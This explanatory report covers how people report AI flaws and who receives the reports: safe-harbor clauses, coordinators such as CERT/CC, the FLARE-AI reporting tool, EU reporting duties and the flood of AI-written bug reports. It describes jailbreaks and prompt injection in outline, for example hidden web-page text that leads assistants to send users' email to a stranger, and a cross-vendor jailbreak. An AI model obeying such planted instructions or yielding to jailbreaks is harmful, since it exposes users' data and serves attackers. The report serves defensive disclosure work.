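The promise of access should be weaker where a single success could be catastrophic. Restoring five accounts may be acceptable if their owners wanted rude poems, but not if they wanted help with a pathogen, because one more conversation could be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet people before letting them test biology questions, which is defensible for biology but would be excessive for tests of bias or false citations.

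Vendors can also ask for evidence of good faith that an honest finder can easily supply. She could register her account and a short test plan before she starts, keep her logs, and report promptly. An abuser could do the same, but having to identify herself and describe the behavior she was looking for would make her easier to catch.

### Comparing the clauses

Safe harbors are much more common in policies that mention AI flaws than in those that don't. Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors and found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI flaws (about 32) and 18% of the 120 others (about 22). Only about a fifth of the vendors therefore have one.

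Policies that mention AI are also more likely to include nearly every other standard element, so the difference probably reflects how thorough the companies' policies are in general. The 67% also includes clauses that protect only security research. Among the policies that don't mention AI, 36% require finders to comply with the law, but three-quarters of those don't specify which laws, so a finder may have to promise to follow rules the vendor hasn't identified.

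In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that safe harbors at the big AI companies mostly covered traditional security problems, such as access to someone else's account. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to model vulnerability research and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of their proposal, though its limits remained unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

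GitHub promises not to take civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It treats qualifying research as authorized under both computer-misuse and copyright law, and grants a limited exemption from its site policies. The exemption is for research done as part of the bounty program, so a finder whose AI flaw GitHub does not accept should ask before relying on it.

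IBM (2025) promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research. Its definition of that term closely follows the Justice Department's, but adds the company to the list of those that testing must avoid harming, so that it reads individuals, the public "and IBM." This condition is reasonable if harm means damage to IBM's systems, but if it includes embarrassment, someone who publishes an accurate account of a serious flaw could lose the protection. The definition also refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a person who finds that a model treats job applicants unfairly would have to argue that bias counts as one.

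HackerOne (2026) introduced an AI clause on January 20, 2026. Companies that adopt it authorize good-faith AI research, agree not to take legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims. The clause covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and tests for unintended output, so finders don't have to describe a jailbreak as a system intrusion to be covered.

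HackerOne's guide to its clauses, HackerOne's advice to the companies that use its platform, also sets three conditions for a good safe harbor:

- It applies by default, including to work done before the finder submits a report. Otherwise she would have to take the risk first and receive protection later.
- The vendor does not decide alone whether she acted in good faith. If they disagree, they look to common practice in security research. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, which left the finder dependent on the company she might have embarrassed.
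- The vendor can't withdraw protection retroactively. A company that changes its policy on Friday still has to honor it for a test done on Monday.

HackerOne turns on its older security clause for all new programs, but each company has to opt in to the AI clause. A badge on the program's page shows whether it has. Once a company adopts the AI clause, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. Adoption does not change the program's scope, so systems the company has not listed stay off limits.

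The guide covers legal action but not account suspensions. An exemption from the terms of service removes one reason to suspend a finder's account, but an automatic filter may still suspend it. A company that adopts HackerOne's clause should therefore add the 2024 proposal's protection against suspension, with a named contact for appeals and a deadline for answering them.

### Claims the vendor cannot waive

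A vendor's promise not to sue a finder binds only that vendor. If a finder tests an online shop's chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI can promise not to sue her for jailbreaking the model, but the shop may still have a claim because it owns the website and its customers' data. If her test exposes a customer's address, the customer may have a claim too. HackerOne's AI clause therefore covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

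The vendor can still reduce the legal risk from third parties. GitHub will not give third parties a finder's name or contact details without her written permission. Before it shares a report's contents, even without identifying her, it notifies her and gets the third party to commit not to take legal action against her. This protects her better than a promise to speak up for her after she has been sued, because it may prevent the lawsuit. It also means an affected company might not get the details until it makes that commitment.

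Prosecutors act for the state, so a company can't drop a criminal case. GitHub's promise not to pursue criminal action means that it won't ask for a prosecution, but the police can still investigate if they learn of the test from another source. Prosecution would be harder if GitHub had authorized the access beforehand, because under both American and British law the crime depends on a lack of authorization. A clause that authorizes the testing therefore protects finders better than one that only promises not to sue.

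A vendor's authorization to test covers only its own systems. A finder who wants to test whether a travel company's AI agent can be tricked into canceling a stranger's flight may need permission from the travel company, the model's developer and the airline.

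## Getting a report to everyone it concerns

A finder who tricks a travel company's AI agent into canceling a stranger's flight has to decide whom to tell. The travel company can make the agent ask the passenger first, the airline can require a second check, and the model's developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions. If the same trick works on other developers' models, those developers and their customers need to know too. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one," and the finder of an AI flaw usually has to answer that question alone.

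### Why the finder does the work

A flaw can affect many products because a jailbreak written for one model often works on others, and because one model may run inside many companies' products. People use Anthropic's Claude on its own website, through its API, and inside products such as Cursor. A flaw in Cursor may come from the model, Cursor's software, or the way they interact. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that outsiders can't list everyone affected because companies often build models into products without telling the public.

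*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reporting systems, found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models may well have the same flaw. A vendor that shares a report helps a rival and admits that its own safeguards failed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call on the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

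Someone who finds a flaw currently has to file the same report separately with each organization. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Most recipients will pay nothing for the report. Many finders therefore stop after telling one vendor, or post the jailbreak on social media.

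A finder who has joined a bounty program may not be free to warn other vendors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programs require nondisclosure agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these leave it unclear whether she may report a jailbreak to another vendor whose model it also works on. She would do well to get written permission to tell other vendors before she submits anything to these programs. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid, but it requires no such agreement and explicitly lets finders tell other affected vendors.

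A finder who contacts a company may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google asks people to report problems with a model's answers through feedback buttons in its products, which let a finder object to one answer but not describe a method that produces many.

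### Coordinators and databases

People who find software flaws can ask a coordinator to get their reports to everyone concerned. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has taken reports from finders, contacted the affected vendors and published advisories. The institute set up a separate team for AI security in 2023. When a report arrives, the two teams review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and companies that build on the affected system, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

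Other organizations mainly keep records. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, and collects reports of real attacks. The AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from anyone and sorts them under security, ethics and performance, while the AI Incident Database draws on news reports. These records help people see patterns across vendors, but a finder can't assume a submission will stay private. Sending a working jailbreak to a public database before the vendors have fixed the flaw may amount to publishing it.

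### One jailbreak on eight services

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, credited to different finders, that each worked on several chatbots with almost the same wording. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and the second affected seven. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought that the number of affected services increased the danger.

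CERT/CC notified five vendors on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25. The first five had 50 days to respond, and X had 17. Microsoft isn't on the list of notified vendors, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

CERT/CC's note states that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but its vendor-by-vendor record contains a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, though the same note lists it among the affected services. Coordination saved the finders a lot of correspondence but didn't produce a clear public record of which vendors had fixed what.

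Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute, says that someone who finds a problem in one model is "not looking across all the vendors" to see who else has it. She wants CERT/CC to do that. Coordinators also told the FLARE-AI researchers that they need to know whether the person reporting a flaw has already told anyone else, and whether they have published it or are about to. Of the 12 reporting systems in the study, only CERT/CC's and Google's collect information about publication.

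### Why jailbreaks don't fit the numbering system

People who coordinate reports of software flaws rely on a shared numbering system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). An authorized organization gives each vulnerability a number and lists the affected products and versions. A company that uses one of those products can then check whether its copy needs a patch. In a 2021 talk, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, the Software Engineering Institute asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning had CVE numbers.

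The system works well enough for coding errors in AI software. In early 2025, CERT/CC published notes on PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, and on PandasAI, a tool for querying data in plain language that let attackers run code through prompt injection. *FLARE-AI* counts only two machine-learning CVEs to date, which is surely too low if flaws like these should be included.

Jailbreaks fit the CVE system much less well. A CVE number is for a weakness that breaks a security property, such as the confidentiality of data, and a model doesn't do that by explaining how to make a poison. Longpre and colleagues add that there is no clear line between a model's normal and exploited states. Vendors also update hosted models without showing users a version number, and outsiders may then be unable to reproduce the flaw.

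It is also unclear how many identification numbers one jailbreak needs. CERT/CC treated its 2025 case as two vulnerabilities, but counting each affected service separately would give 15. Reworded versions of a jailbreak are also hard to count, because it is unclear whether they are separate flaws or duplicates.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending software's disclosure practices to flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. One of its authors acknowledges in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the adapted numbering process is mostly untested. The organizers of the 2024 DEF CON contest tried parts of it. A flaw number is of little use to someone using a chatbot on a website, because she can't install a patch. It is more useful to a company that builds products on the model, or to two vendors trying to find out whether they have received the same attack.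 For the vendors, a shared name and a private set of test prompts might be enough.

### Three proposals from 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for getting reports to the right people. Its 34 authors include people from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and CERT/CC's parent institute.

The first proposal is a standard report for finders to use. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags to help vendors set priorities. For bad outputs, the finder would also state how often they appear. That figure is especially useful when a flaw transfers between models, since the same prompt might trigger it 60% of the time on one model and 5% on another.

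They also want every vendor to run a disclosure program that covers safety as well as security, with a safe harbor for finders. Longpre and Appel, who summarize the proposals, say an email address for reports is not enough. A finder should be able to report anonymously and still answer questions while the vendor reproduces and fixes the flaw.

The third proposal is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to the affected developers, app makers, hosting sites and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and consider requests for more time.

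A standard report saves the finder typing, and broad programs give her somewhere to send it, but she would still have to work out which vendors have the flaw. Only the center would do that for her. It is also the hardest of the three to create, because it needs funding, staff who can test many models, and the trust of competing companies, which would be sending it working attacks.

### What 12 reporting systems collect

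FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is also the name of a tool that puts parts of these proposals into practice. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine experts at AI developers and 14 at universities. The table shows seven of the 12 systems.

| System | Whose flaws it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
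|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI program | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AVID | Anyone's | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | 15 | 53 | No |

The researchers last looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed. They identified five problems.

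First, finders don't know where to report flaws. Many of the AI researchers interviewed had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. The 12 systems also differ in their basic terms. Nine provide a way to make a flaw public and eight coordinate with other organizations, but only three accept anonymous reports. A finder who fears that OpenAI will suspend her account could report anonymously to CERT/CC and let it contact OpenAI.

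The second problem is scope. Two of OpenAI's channels may cover the same flaw. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty program. The databases also sort harms into different categories, so their records are hard to combine.

Third, the forms collect different information and often leave out what engineers need. To investigate a report about Claude, Anthropic needs to know the model version, whether the finder used the website or another company's product, and where she was, because local laws differ. Most reporting systems have a standard field only for the model's name. Longer forms don't necessarily help. MITRE's has more than seven times as many fields as OpenAI's but covers only 19 kinds of information, compared with OpenAI's 11.

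The fourth problem is that recipients seldom pass reports on, and they have no common machine-readable format for exchanging them. The fifth is that someone who finds child sexual abuse material may commit a crime merely by submitting it. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this within its reporting process, although Google has a separate channel for illegal content.

The experts disagreed about how long a form should be. Finders wanted few questions, while the companies that receive reports wanted detail. FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It shows finders only the questions that apply to their case.

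### One report in eight steps

Suppose a finder hides text in a web page that makes three vendors' assistants send their user's email to a stranger. She has tested it only on her own accounts.

In FLARE-AI's first step, she is asked whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last question, the system would stop the report and direct her to the authorities that handle such material. She answers yes only to the second, so the system treats the flaw as a vulnerability, not an incident.

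In the second step she selects the three assistants and their versions, and can leave an email address. If she doesn't know whose model a product uses, she can mark the system as unknown.

She completes the rest of the report in the next five steps. She picks the kind of harm before describing it, because the people consulted thought the categories would help finders write a better description. She rates the severity for one victim and for society separately. She explains how to reproduce the attack, attaches her logs with a note on each file, and describes her plans for publication. The system also shows her the policies of the vendors she has selected, so she can identify the rule each assistant broke.

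In the eighth step, she downloads the finished report and chooses who should get it. The system suggests the three vendors, along with suitable coordinators and databases, and she can change the list. By default, the system keeps no copy on its own servers.

The last step only partly works as planned so far. When the tool was released as a demo in July 2026, it sent reports directly to only a few organizations, which had agreed to receive them. It listed the others, and the finder had to send the report to them herself. CERT/CC is one of the organizations that receive reports directly, so it may be the most useful recipient to select.

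The researchers had security testers use the form to report real flaws the testers had found earlier, then improved it based on their complaints. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws, or vendors to check reports and fix flaws sooner. A fair test would compare similar flaws reported with and without the form, and track each one until the vendor fixed it.

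The tool will probably have only a modest effect on fixes. It saves a finder hours of typing, but a vendor can still take weeks to reply, or never reply. Easy distribution may also give vendors more work, since 100 worthless reports sent to 12 recipients each become 1,200 reports to check. Having a coordinator check reports first would avoid most of that work but delay urgent reports.

### What vendors must report by law

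European law requires vendors to report some problems to the authorities, but a private report from a finder rarely triggers these duties. The table gives the main reporting deadlines in the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, both adopted in 2024, and in the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| Rule | What the vendor reports | First deadline | Recipient |
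|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of practice, same models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office |
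| Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting; severe security incidents | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

A serious incident under the AI Act involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects applicants could qualify, but a jailbreak normally would not if its finder has only demonstrated it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable ones, have applied since August 2025.

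The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU and the online services those products depend on, so it may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. From September 11, 2026, a vendor must report a vulnerability after learning that a malicious attacker has exploited it. A finder's careful test on her own account doesn't trigger this duty. The vendor must also inform affected users.

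From December 11, 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to have a policy on coordinated disclosure and to report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever makes or maintains that component. That will help when a flaw is in software several companies share. But neither Act gives a vendor a general duty to tell its competitors that a jailbreak probably works on their models too.

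In the United States, three House members introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* on June 18, 2026. It would create a voluntary program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the House Science Committee's summary, the bill includes a national database and common definitions. The database could make flaws easier to compare, but a vendor that ignores finders' emails could also ignore a voluntary program.

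Duties that depend on what a vendor knows can also give it a reason to avoid learning about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help people sue them. A dated notice from a coordinator makes it harder for a vendor to claim it didn't know about a flaw.

### How widely to share a working attack

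Every additional recipient is another person who might leak the attack. If each of 12 recipients has a 2% chance of leaking it, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 22%.

With three recipients, the risk is about 6%. The extra risk of sending the report to all 12 may be worth taking if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, but it is hard to justify if nine of the recipients can do nothing about the flaw.

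There is a good argument for sharing the attack itself with those who can fix the flaw. CSET's *Securing AI* points out that defenders of ordinary software can often tell whether they have a vulnerability without exploiting it, but that this seems less true of machine learning. A vendor that receives only a general description of a jailbreak may be unable to confirm the flaw or test a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples, so a single working prompt could protect against many variants.

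Other recipients need much less detail. The travel company needs to know that planted text can hijack its agent and that a confirmation step would help, but not which prompt works best for the attack. Longpre and colleagues plan to give the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases. A coordinator could reduce the risk further by testing the attack on other vendors' models and contacting only the vendors whose models fail.

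If a finder tells one vendor about a flaw, waits for its fix and then publishes, she gives attackers a working method against every affected vendor she didn't tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers at the same time and keep the details private while the developers work on fixes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers, so he knows the problem well but also has working relationships with the companies.

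When anyone can download a model, nobody has a list of the people running it, so the finder of a flaw can't notify them all at once. The developer can't change their copies either. The only way to tell everyone concerned is to publish the report, so the finder should first give the developer and the main hosting sites time to prepare a warning or a filter.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that the clearinghouse notify governments. The suspension of Fable 5 shows why the form of that notice matters, since officials heard about Amazon's finding in a phone call. A written report with the evidence, a severity rating and test results from other models would at least have given both sides the same facts.

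## Checking reports when AI writes many of them

A finder can have an AI model write a report in minutes and send it to a dozen companies, each of which must then check whether it is true. The effort of finding and describing a bug used to limit the number of reports. AI tools have removed much of that effort, for false reports as well as true ones, and in 2026 several well-known bounty programs cut their rewards, restricted entry or stopped accepting some reports.

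### What it takes to check a report

Suppose a report claims that an overlong file name makes a program crash and might let an attacker run code. The triager checks that the program and version are in scope, then searches older reports for the same bug, which another finder may have described differently. She installs the right version, builds a test file from the finder's instructions and runs the test. If the program crashes, she works out whether an attacker could cause the crash from outside, rates the bug's severity and passes the report to the engineers who maintain that code.

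If the program doesn't crash, she can't close the report yet, because she may have used the wrong settings or the finder may have left out a step. She reads the code or asks for more detail, and an AI-written reply may point her to a different part of the program, where she has to start again. Disproving a convincing false report can therefore take longer than confirming a good one.

The sender has little reason to care how long a report takes to check. If an invented report costs a few cents to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $500, it is worth about $5 to the sender. The vendor pays for the triager's time whatever the outcome, and if it ignores the queue, it may miss a flaw that criminals will find.

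### Four times as many reports

In this illustrative example, the number of reports quadruples while the number of valid ones only doubles. A valid report takes four hours to handle. An invalid one takes an hour on average, because reviewers can reject many of them at a glance.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 400 |
| Valid reports | 20 | 40 |
| Hours spent on valid reports | 80 | 160 |
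| Hours spent on invalid reports | 80 | 360 |
| Total hours | 160 | 520 |
| Hours per valid report | 8 | 13 |

The vendor spends 360 more hours to get 20 more valid reports, or 18 hours for each additional one, which is more than the overall average. A large company might gladly spend that time. If AI also makes false reports more convincing, so that each takes two hours to check, the total rises to 880 hours, or an average of 22 per valid report.

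A vendor that still has only one full-time triager finds fewer valid reports than before the increase. In 160 hours a month she can handle about 123 of the 400 reports, and only about 12 of those are valid, compared with 20 before. The other 277 join a backlog, which reaches about 830 reports after three months. If she takes them in order, a serious flaw reported at that point waits nearly seven months for its first check.

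### What curl, GitHub and Google did

Volunteer projects have the least money to hire more staff. curl, a free tool that many programs use to transfer data, started its bounty in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg, who leads the project, writes that more than 15% of reports used to be real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. The curl team once received seven AI-generated reports in 16 hours, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions*.

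curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 but still accepts unpaid reports. Stenberg also blames people for this decision, because human reporters were doing worse work and arguing hard for high severity ratings without helping to fix anything. HackerOne's data complicates his explanation. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. Anyone could have pointed the same AI tools at those projects, so neither the tools nor the money fully explains curl's trouble, and Stenberg says he doesn't know the exact reason.

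By April he was seeing far less junk and more credible AI-written reports, according to ThreatCluster's *Increased AI-Generated Security Reports Overwhelm Open Source Maintainers*. Ending the rewards may have discouraged junk reports, or the models may have improved. The workload remained high because many reports described real bugs, and someone still had to determine that they posed no serious security risk.

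GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells an AI coding assistant, tightened its rules in steps. In May it began to require a working demonstration and replaced cash with merchandise for some low-risk findings, according to daily.dev. It still welcomed AI-assisted work if a person had checked it. From July 27 it split its program in two, as GitHub (2026) announced, and set these rewards:

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
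|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public reward for a critical flaw had been $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To qualify for the invitation-only program, a finder needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. A newcomer who finds one critical flaw gets in, but earns at least $20,000 less for that flaw than an existing member would. She can also submit only a limited number of reports, up to four at first, until her HackerOne score is high enough.

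Google first asked for better evidence. In March, its open-source program began to require stronger proof for some projects, such as a reproduction in Google's automated testing system or a fix the project had already accepted, according to Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) said Google was refusing AI-generated submissions, but in the announcement it quotes, Google only asks for better proof.

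That evidently wasn't enough, because on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the program because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The program had paid between $100 and $31,337, and it still takes reports about weaknesses in how Google builds and distributes the software. Markovic reports that Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* describes the program as suspended until that year.

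Apple took a milder step in June by limiting how many reports each finder can have open at once. Finders who reach the undisclosed limit reportedly wait 30 days before they can file again, though they may ask for more capacity (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Intel also suspended its bounty. Experts suspect AI-written reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, but Intel has not confirmed this.

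### Whether AI companies have the same trouble

These programs mostly cover ordinary software, but AI vendors use the same platforms and the same kinds of reviewer. OpenAI takes reports through Bugcrowd, and Anthropic takes them through HackerOne. Bugcrowd's submissions reportedly more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026.

The AI programs provide little direct evidence, because the public figures for OpenAI and Anthropic cover only rewarded reports. The companies' decisions suggest that they still want more reports. Google kept its dedicated AI program open when its open-source program stopped taking reports of product flaws. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November and plans an AI-assisted testing sprint with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). OpenAI can afford many more triagers than curl can,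 and it can use its own models to help them.

AI companies also sell the tools that produce these reports. ITPro reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business were among the companies that pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security organizations, partly to help maintainers deal with junk reports. The donation is useful, but a company whose model writes a false report still owes nothing to the person who has to check it.

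### Valid reports written with AI

AI also finds real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections in curl. Curl's bounty confirmed 87 vulnerabilities, so at least some of these reports probably concerned ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. On HackerOne, submissions reportedly rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, while the valid share stayed at about 25%. The number of valid reports would therefore also have risen by about 76%, although some commentators saw the increase as a surge of invalid reports.

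Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026 and 966 in September. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* links the increase to new AI models. Microsoft was using such a model itself, so these figures show what the tools can find but don't measure how well outsiders use them.

The best-documented outside case became public in September 2026. That July, three researchers at the security company Hacktron examined Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's help forum. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 found a flaw in the software but couldn't turn it into a working attack, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the next day the researchers could get into some forum users' accounts.

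The three researchers, Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini (2026), later wrote in *Hacking OpenAI* that they took control of the forum early on July 25 and reported it through OpenAI's bounty a few hours later. They then showed that a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system let them into employees' ChatGPT accounts. They used one of these accounts to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's private code, proving their access without reading anything sensitive. They added this to the report and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first submission and paid $6,500 on September 1. That payment was too early to qualify for the back payment OpenAI offered in November.

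The team finished the work in less than three days with Claude, and Pedhapati told CBS News that it would have taken him two to three months without it. That is his own estimate, and he and his colleagues were already experienced hackers who had suspected that the forum could give them access to OpenAI's other services. A beginner with the same model might have sent Discourse a vague warning about its image software.

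The case also shows how triage can reject a good report. OpenAI's rules excluded the forum, and the company later said its award covered only the flaw on its own side. A triager who read only the first version of the report might have closed it as out of scope. The researchers also messaged friends at OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much time that saved, but a finder without friends there would have had to wait in the queue.

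OpenAI now works with Hacktron to look for vulnerabilities in its systems, according to Hacktron's media page, *メディア*. A vendor that banned AI-written reports would lose finders like Hacktron, while people who send junk reports could deny having used AI.

### When the evidence is a model's answer

Unlike Hacktron's attack, many flaws in a model's behavior can't be reproduced on demand. OpenAI requires an agent hijack to succeed at least half the time, which limits how many runs a triager needs, but she still has to read the results and decide which ones count.

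A security specialist may also be unable to judge the reports alone. She can see that a program has crashed, but she can't tell whether a chatbot's account of a chemical process would work, or whether its advice on a rare disease is dangerous. Suppose a quarter of the 360 invalid reports in the example look plausible enough to need an expert's opinion, as do all 40 valid ones, and each opinion takes two hours. The experts then spend 260 hours, which raises the total to 780 hours, or 19.5 hours per valid report. A vendor also can't easily hire toxicologists at short notice. The biology jailbreak programs avoid some of this work because experts can settle the questions and the scoring in advance.

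A leak can be just as hard to recognize. Uzonyi (2026) describes in *URGENT* how ChatGPT gave him what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use. According to Bugcrowd's records, a reviewer closed his first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof, and a related report was marked as a duplicate. After Uzonyi filed again, a broader review at OpenAI found a real technical issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed it, gave it the top priority rating and paid $2,000.

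Uzonyi's account is inconsistent about whose data he saw. In his summary, he says OpenAI confirmed that it was another user's, but he later says OpenAI did not confirm this. The triager faced the same uncertainty. In the invoice case, she could open the stranger's invoice herself, but here she had only text from a system that often produces made-up text, and she could not find out where it came from by repeating the prompt.

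Uzonyi recommends that a reviewer with access to the vendor's internal records check claims of a leak before anyone closes them. He is right, because only the vendor can tell a real leak from an invented one. His argument that specific, consistent details make a leak more likely to be real is much less convincing, because language models readily generate made-up names, dates and diagnostic codes that fit together, and someone faking a report can request as many as they like.

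### Whom the remedies keep out

Every way of reducing junk also keeps out some good reports.

| Remedy | Example | Who may be kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the attack works | GitHub, Google | Finders of rare flaws, or of flaws they can't demonstrate safely |
| Reputation threshold | GitHub | Newcomers whose first reports fail |
| Deposit | Rejected by curl | People who can't pay or don't trust the reviewers |
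| Invitation-only tier | GitHub | Skilled people whom the vendor doesn't know |
| Automated triage | Some platforms | Finders whose reports look unusual |
| Lower rewards | GitHub, curl | Professionals who need the income |

Proof works best when a computer can check it. Stenberg says that proposed code changes cause curl less trouble than bug reports, because about 200 automated checks run before a person needs to look. A working attack on ordinary software can be similarly easy to check, since the triager only has to run it. But for a chatbot, the proof may be just a transcript, which anyone can fake. Requiring proof may also lead finders to go further than they should. Hacktron entered employees' accounts to show how serious the flaw was, and a less careful team might have read what was in them.

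Reputation thresholds place no burden on established finders. The four initial reports that GitHub allows give a newcomer a fair chance, provided that the triagers judge them correctly. But someone who sends junk can open a new account and get four more. Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and settings didn't protect curl.

A deposit can make junk reports unprofitable. If the sender pays $10 and loses it when the vendor rejects her report, the junk report that was worth about $5 now loses her almost $5 on average. A finder with a 50% chance of a $500 reward would still expect to make $245. But Stenberg points out that international payments and refund disputes would create work, and that a fee would stop some people from reporting genuine flaws. Finders would also lose money when the vendor wrongly rejected a report, as Uzonyi would have when the reviewer closed his first one.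 It would be better to return the deposit for any honest report, though the triager would then have to judge honesty too.

Modest cuts to rewards discourage professionals more than people who send junk. If the vendor halves the $500 reward, the junk report is still worth $2.50 to a sender who spends a few cents on it, but a professional who needs 40 hours to find a bug may leave. Ending rewards altogether, as curl did, removes the sender's financial motive, but the project then depends on goodwill and on people who find bugs for other reasons. GitHub's split is more sensible because it keeps high rewards for proven finders, although newcomers get lower rewards for their first good reports.

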